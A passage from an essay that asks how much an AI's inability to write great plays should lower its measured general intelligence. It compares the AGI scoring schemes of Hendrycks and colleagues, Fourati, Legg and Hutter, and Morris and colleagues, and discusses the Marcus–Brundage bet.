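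Most of the experiments also reward imitation. A judge who asks which excerpt sounds more like Virginia Woolf can compare it with Woolf's prose, and the Sorbonne team had Molière's plays. Neither Woolf nor Molière had such a model for their own mature style. An AI can't learn a new style by fine-tuning on an author's complete works, because no one has written works in that style yet. The line between imitation and originality isn't perfectly sharp, since Shakespeare borrowed heavily and most writers begin by imitating someone. But a perfect new play in Shakespeare's style would still be a lesser achievement than the originals, because its author could learn from them.

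Reputations also take time to form. Samuel Pepys saw *A Midsummer Night's Dream* in 1662 and called it the most insipid, ridiculous play he had ever seen. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* so that Lear survives and Cordelia marries, and English theatres preferred versions of his ending for about 150 years. A panel of informed judges in 1700 might well have ranked Tate's version above Shakespeare's.

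No play from 2026, by a human or an AI, has had time to become an acknowledged masterpiece, so the absence of one by an AI is weaker evidence against AI's ability than it looks. But a panel can already judge whether an AI's play is as good as the best new plays by people.

### What a fair test would need

The organisers could commission full-length plays from several AI systems and an equal number of accomplished playwrights, on the same unfamiliar subject and for the same number of actors. They would have to decide how much help each author gets. Human playwrights usually get notes from a director, so each AI could reasonably get the same number of notes, but not 20,000 exchanges. If somebody picks an AI's best play out of a hundred, the playwrights should also be allowed to submit the best of many drafts.

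A good cast can rescue a weak script, so each play would need at least two productions by companies chosen at random. Actors, critics and audiences shouldn't know which plays the AI wrote. Playwrights often attend rehearsals, so the human authors would have to stay away and answer the director's questions in writing, as the AI would.

Hiding whether a human or an AI wrote a work may affect its ratings less than people expect. *Know Your Author* (2026) compared ratings of short stories that were labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. The average scores were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and differences this small could be due to chance. But a theatre critic who has taken a public position on AI may be more biased than an ordinary reader of short fiction, and hiding the author's name is easy.

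The test would also have to be large. Suppose judges would prefer the AI's play in 60 percent of all possible pairs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organisers would need about 190 independent pairs of plays. Larger audiences couldn't make up for having fewer pairs, because a thousand spectators at the same two plays are reacting to the same two scripts. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 2,160 judgements of quality for their fine-tuned models, but those judgements covered only 30 AI excerpts. Giving each play two productions would mean 760 productions for 190 pairs, so the organisers would probably have to settle for readings.

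Even then, the contest would mainly measure the quality of the average play. An AI that wrote 189 dull plays and one as good as *King Lear* would lose, even though the one play would prove it could reach Shakespeare's level. Judges should therefore also name any play they think exceptional, and other judges should reassess those plays ten or twenty years later. Including some excellent but forgotten old plays, in modernised language, would help show whether the judges recognise quality without a famous name attached.

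### Which version of the gap is real?

The version of the thought experiment in which the AI can't write a play at all is out of date. Le Chat supplied all the words of *L'Astrologue*, and the models in *DramaBench* can carry on a dramatic scene. We don't yet know whether an AI working alone can write a full play as good as an ordinary professional's, because the *DramaBench* excerpts are too short to show it and the Molière team gave Le Chat too much help. There is also no good evidence that any AI has reached Shakespeare's level, or that no AI could.

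The evidence doesn't show that plays are AI's only weakness. AI also repeats plots in its stories, and its research papers do poorly with expert reviewers. Its weaknesses are therefore broader than those of the hypothetical AI, which makes today's AI a poor example of a system that can do everything except write great plays. Its literary weakness is probably also less severe than in the most extreme versions of the hypothetical, since AI already writes short passages that many readers, and sometimes experts, prefer to good human work.

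For short prose, at least, the weakness seems to have come largely from how developers trained the models, since a small amount of further training reversed the experts' verdict. A shortage of text isn't the cause. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a court's finding that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books from a single pirate library, and it would be strange if any leading model hadn't been trained on Shakespeare. Researchers could try similar further training for drama by fine-tuning a current model on whole plays and having it write complete new ones. If experts still clearly preferred the human plays, that would be better evidence than we have now that some part of playwriting is hard for AI to learn.

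## How much should one gap lower a score for general intelligence?

Even if researchers knew exactly how well an AI writes plays, they would still have to decide how much that ability should count toward general intelligence. Anyone who sums up an AI's abilities in a single number or grade makes that decision in advance by choosing what to test, how to weight it and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such choices arbitrary. Depending on these choices, an AI that can do everything except write great plays can get full marks or almost nothing.

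### An essay instead of a play

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors published in October 2025, sets out one of the most detailed scoring schemes. They based it on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The scheme gives ten broad abilities 10 points each, and an AI that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

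| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Some of these numbers are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to rules that change without warning. The paper relates this ability to the ARC-AGI-3 games, which newer models have mastered. But the paper tests adaptation with a card-sorting task, so mastering the games doesn't guarantee a model the point.

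Writing is worth 3 points out of 100. The sample tasks are a sentence containing the words "ocean," "moon" and "tide", a paragraph on the benefits of exercise, and an essay about remote work. An AI gets all 3 points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school, and passes checks that it hasn't just memorised its answers. Neither the sample tasks nor the GRE essays require a plot, characters or dialogue. GPT-4 already got all 3 points.

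The AI in the thought experiment could therefore score 100 without being able to write a play at all. This fits the paper's aim of testing what well-educated people can often do, since most of them have never written a play. The paper also treats complex tasks as combinations of more basic abilities. Understanding a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory. If an AI had full marks in all ten abilities and still couldn't write a recognisable scene, we might suspect that the list was missing an ability.

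Hendrycks and his co-authors warn against relying on the total score alone. An AI could score 90 overall but zero on storing long-term memories, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

They also describe workarounds that make such a weakness easy to miss. Developers can give a model a very large working memory, so that it rereads a whole project instead of remembering it. This is expensive, and it fails on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. In the Molière project, the workaround was the experts' judgement, which made up for whatever Le Chat lacked.

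Suppose someone added playwriting to the scheme as one of ten equal abilities. An AI that couldn't write plays and an AI that couldn't form memories would both score 90, even though the one without memory would struggle with almost any job that lasts longer than a day and the other would struggle only with writing plays. The paper uses equal weights partly because it is uncertain which abilities matter most in an AI, and it accepts that other weights could be reasonable.

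### Strict and lenient averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores at all. A sum has high compensability, which means that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. He thinks general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", or adequate ability in every essential domain, and he proposes a family of averages that can be as strict about this as the examiner likes:

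average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, from 0 to 1. The examiner raises each score to the power p, takes the ordinary mean, and then reverses the first step by raising the result to the power 1/p. The number p is the compensability exponent, and lowering it gives the weakest scores more influence:

- When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean, the everyday average.
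- At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the value it approaches as p shrinks. This is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root.
- When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for every score.
- As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, as in Majumdar's worst-case rule.

A single score of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero and make the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces any zero with 0.000001.

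Suppose that playwriting is one of ten domains, and that the AI scores 1 in the other nine and 0 in playwriting. Its arithmetic mean is 0.90. With the 0 replaced by 0.000001, its geometric mean is about 0.25 and its harmonic mean is about 0.00001. Fourati's preferred score, which averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, is about 0.38.

| Average | No plays, one domain in 10 | Competent plays (0.5), one domain in 10 | No plays, one task in 1,000 |
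|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Geometric | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Harmonic | 0.00001 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| Fourati's combined score | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The choice of average hardly affects the overall score if the AI writes competent plays, so strict and lenient examiners disagree only about an AI whose plays are close to worthless.

The last column shows how much the score depends on how the examiner divides up the tasks. If playwriting is one task in a thousand instead of one domain in ten, the geometric mean rises from 0.25 to about 0.99, although the AI is no better at anything. The harmonic mean stays very low, and the examiner would need about a million tasks to raise it to 0.5.

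The choice of average also changes real scores. GPT-4 got full marks for four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero for the fifth, culture. Fourati shows that its score for the whole domain is 80 percent by the arithmetic mean and about 6 percent by the geometric mean. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning is 70, 19 or 5.5 percent, depending on which average he takes over its five parts and whether he weights the parts.

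The score also depends on the floor. Raising the floor from 0.000001 to 0.001 would raise the geometric mean for the AI that can't write plays from 0.25 to 0.50. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect, but nobody knows what a play one-millionth as good as a great one would look like.

Strict averages also, oddly, give an AI far more credit for learning to write terrible plays than for going from competent plays to great ones. If its playwriting score rose from 0 to 0.01, its geometric mean would rise from 0.25 to 0.63, but if the score rose from 0.5 to 1, the mean would rise only from 0.93 to 1. Some difference is reasonable because a complete inability is more worrying than mediocrity, but the size of the difference here comes mostly from the floor.

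By Fourati's figures, GPT-5 scores 58 percent by the arithmetic mean (one point more than in *A Definition of AGI*), 16 by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. Its combined score is 24, and nearly all of the drop from 58 comes from its zero for storing memories. GPT-4's combined score is 7. Fourati imagines an otherwise identical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage. By his formula, its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55.

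Fourati supports the stricter scores by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24 percent is close to the 10 and 18 percent that two versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence because the two kinds of score measure different things, and they would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

He has a better argument from engineering, where a system's weakest part often limits the whole. An AI that can't store memories will do worse at many other things, however well it reasons. But the AI in the thought experiment does everything else well. If that is coherent, its bad plays don't limit its other work, so playwriting isn't essential in the way that would justify a strict average. The argument would apply only if the bad plays came from a weakness that also hurt its other work, and then the examiner should mark the AI down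 for that weakness directly.

### Multiplying abilities

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Armstrong used an even simpler strict rule. He wanted to know whether a specialist could be more powerful than a generalist, so he set an imaginary mind's power equal to the product of its social, spatial and scientific intelligence. He multiplied them because he thought a more balanced rival would overpower any mind that was very weak in one of the three.

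He then supposed that three different minds would take equal effort to build. The table gives their power and adds a fourth mind that, like the playwriting AI, has one weakness. The last column shows the score a perfectly balanced mind would need in each ability to have the same power.

| Mind | Power | Equally powerful balanced mind |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 10 in each |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | about 12.6 in each |
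| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | about 13.6 in each |
| (100, 100, 5) | 50,000 | about 36.8 in each |

The specialist, (100, 5, 5), is the most powerful of Armstrong's three, even though multiplication favours balance. He concluded that the most effective and dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one area. This conclusion depends on his assumption about effort, which he called possible but didn't try to establish.

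The last column is the geometric mean of each mind's scores. For a fixed list of abilities, it ranks minds in the same order as Armstrong's rule. But under Armstrong's rule, a score of 5 instead of 100 in one ability divides a mind's power by 20, whether the list has three abilities or a thousand. The same weakness lowers the geometric mean less as the list grows.

Multiplying scores makes sense when every ability is necessary for some goal. To win an election, an AI must understand people, however good it is at physics. But hardly any goal outside the theatre requires writing great plays. If we added playwriting to Armstrong's list, an AI that scored 0 on it would be rated as having no power at all, even if it could win every election and run every company.

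### Every environment at once

Legg and Hutter took a different approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula with no list of human abilities in it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions. It could be a program, or a person pressing buttons.
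- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. A theatre could be an environment too, if the agent supplied a script, observed the audience and got a reward for applause.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
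- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π) is the total, which is the agent's universal intelligence.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all have an equal share. The weights favour simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

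Suppose that the shortest description of a theatre audience took 30 bits. Its weight would be 2^(−30), or about one billionth, so an AI that always bored that audience would lose at most a billionth of a point. The real description would be much longer. The word "play" alone takes 32 bits in a standard text file, and a program that behaved like an audience would need to contain a language, a sense of humour and a lot of knowledge about people. Its weight would therefore be far too small to matter. Counting every possible audience separately wouldn't increase the loss much, because each description would have to include all of that.

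The formula lowers an AI's score very little for being unable to write great plays, and this may be a merit. An intelligent alien who had never met a human being would also fail to write a great play for a human audience, and this would tell us very little about its intelligence. The simple environments test something more basic, because the agent has to discover the rules for itself. In the coin game, always guessing one head is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would eventually notice if they weren't and change its guess.

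But the same weights mean that the AI's successes add almost nothing to its score. Patients, juries and customers are about as complicated as audiences, so medicine, law and business barely affect the score either. If two AIs did equally well in every simple environment, their scores could differ by less than a billionth, even if one could do everything except write great plays and the other was helpless at anything involving people. This seems to me a serious defect in a measure of what an AI can do. The formula makes more sense as a measure of the capacity to learn, since an agent that does well in a huge variety of simple environments might well learn medicine or drama with enough experience.

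The weights also depend on which programming language we use to describe the environments. If someone designed a language with a one-bit command for "theatre audience", writing bad plays could lower an AI's score by half a point. Legg and Hutter have no such language in mind, but even their abstract formula involves a choice about what counts as simple. Chollet makes that kind of choice openly, by letting the examiner give more weight to the tasks people value.

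Nobody can calculate an AI's exact universal intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that no program can find the shortest description of every environment, because of the halting problem. It suggests using a substitute that also accounts for how long a program runs. A practical test would need such a substitute and a finite sample of environments, and someone would have to decide whether that sample should include playwriting.

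### Grades with a cut-off

An examiner can avoid averages by setting a standard and asking whether the AI meets it often enough. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, do this with five grades of performance. An "Emerging" AI is at least as good as an unskilled person. The higher grades compare it with adults who have the relevant skill:

- Competent: at least as good as the 50th percentile
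- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A general AI gets a grade if it meets that grade's standard on *most* cognitive tasks. An AI that outdoes everyone at nearly everything is therefore still graded Superhuman, even if its plays are terrible.

The restriction to skilled adults raises the standard for each task. Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. By the same reasoning, an AI rated Competent at playwriting has to match the median person who can write plays, which is much harder than matching a typical adult's first attempt.

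The paper tolerates gaps in ability, with one exception. It treats metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, as prerequisites for generality, so strength elsewhere can't make up for lacking them. An AI that writes bad plays because it has never seen one can still meet this condition. An AI that has been taught well and still can't write a scene might not, although the paper doesn't specify how many failures to learn would disqualify it.

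*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on these levels, argues that existing measures don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a broader list of mental abilities that an AGI should match. Each ability added to the list makes the plays count for less under an arithmetic mean or a "most tasks" rule, but under a harmonic mean it creates another chance for one very low score to sharply lower the total.

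Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, and keep it separate from how autonomous an AI is and how complex its goals are. Above a baseline of zero, they distinguish five degrees:

1. The AI has mastered one task, such as a single game.
2. It has mastered a family of related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works in several domains that need different mental abilities.
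4. It works in the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

The AI that can't write great plays would reach the fourth degree but not the fifth, so its one gap lowers its score by one degree. An AI that works in only 51 percent of human domains would also reach the fourth degree, and so might a very versatile person. No individual human reaches the fifth. The scale therefore distinguishes an AI with no gaps from an AI with one, but it gives the same score to an AI with one gap and an AI with gaps in almost half of human domains.

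Literature counts for much more in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks. They say four of the tasks are ones we might expect of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four test the limits of the most proficient people. The last four are Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays, Nobel-level discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, Brundage can win only if it does all eight other tasks, including making Nobel-level discoveries.

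The AI must write the books and screenplays "with little or no human involvement", which would rule out anything like the 20,000 exchanges behind *L'Astrologue*. The books must also include fiction and non-fiction.

Downes (2025), who writes about education, thinks such tasks have little to do with general intelligence, since we would never require a student to write a Pulitzer-level book before agreeing that she was generally intelligent. That is a good objection to making any one of these tasks compulsory. The bet doesn't do so, though two of its ten tasks require prize-level writing. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which gives a decent essay full marks for writing. The two standards are compatible, because the definition describes a well-educated adult, while Marcus drew the bet's tasks partly from criteria for matching the best human beings. But quoting only one of them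 could badly mislead readers about what he thinks an AGI must be able to write.

The bet runs until the end of 2027, and the judges may then take months to decide. Brundage gave odds of ten to one, staking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Both men have pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only which of them chooses the charities. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him. Around January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus together gave him a 17 percent chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. There have been nearly two years of progress since that forecast.

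With any cut-off, how much one gap matters depends on how many others there are. Brundage would lose the bet over bad screenplays only if AI had also failed at two or more of the other tasks.
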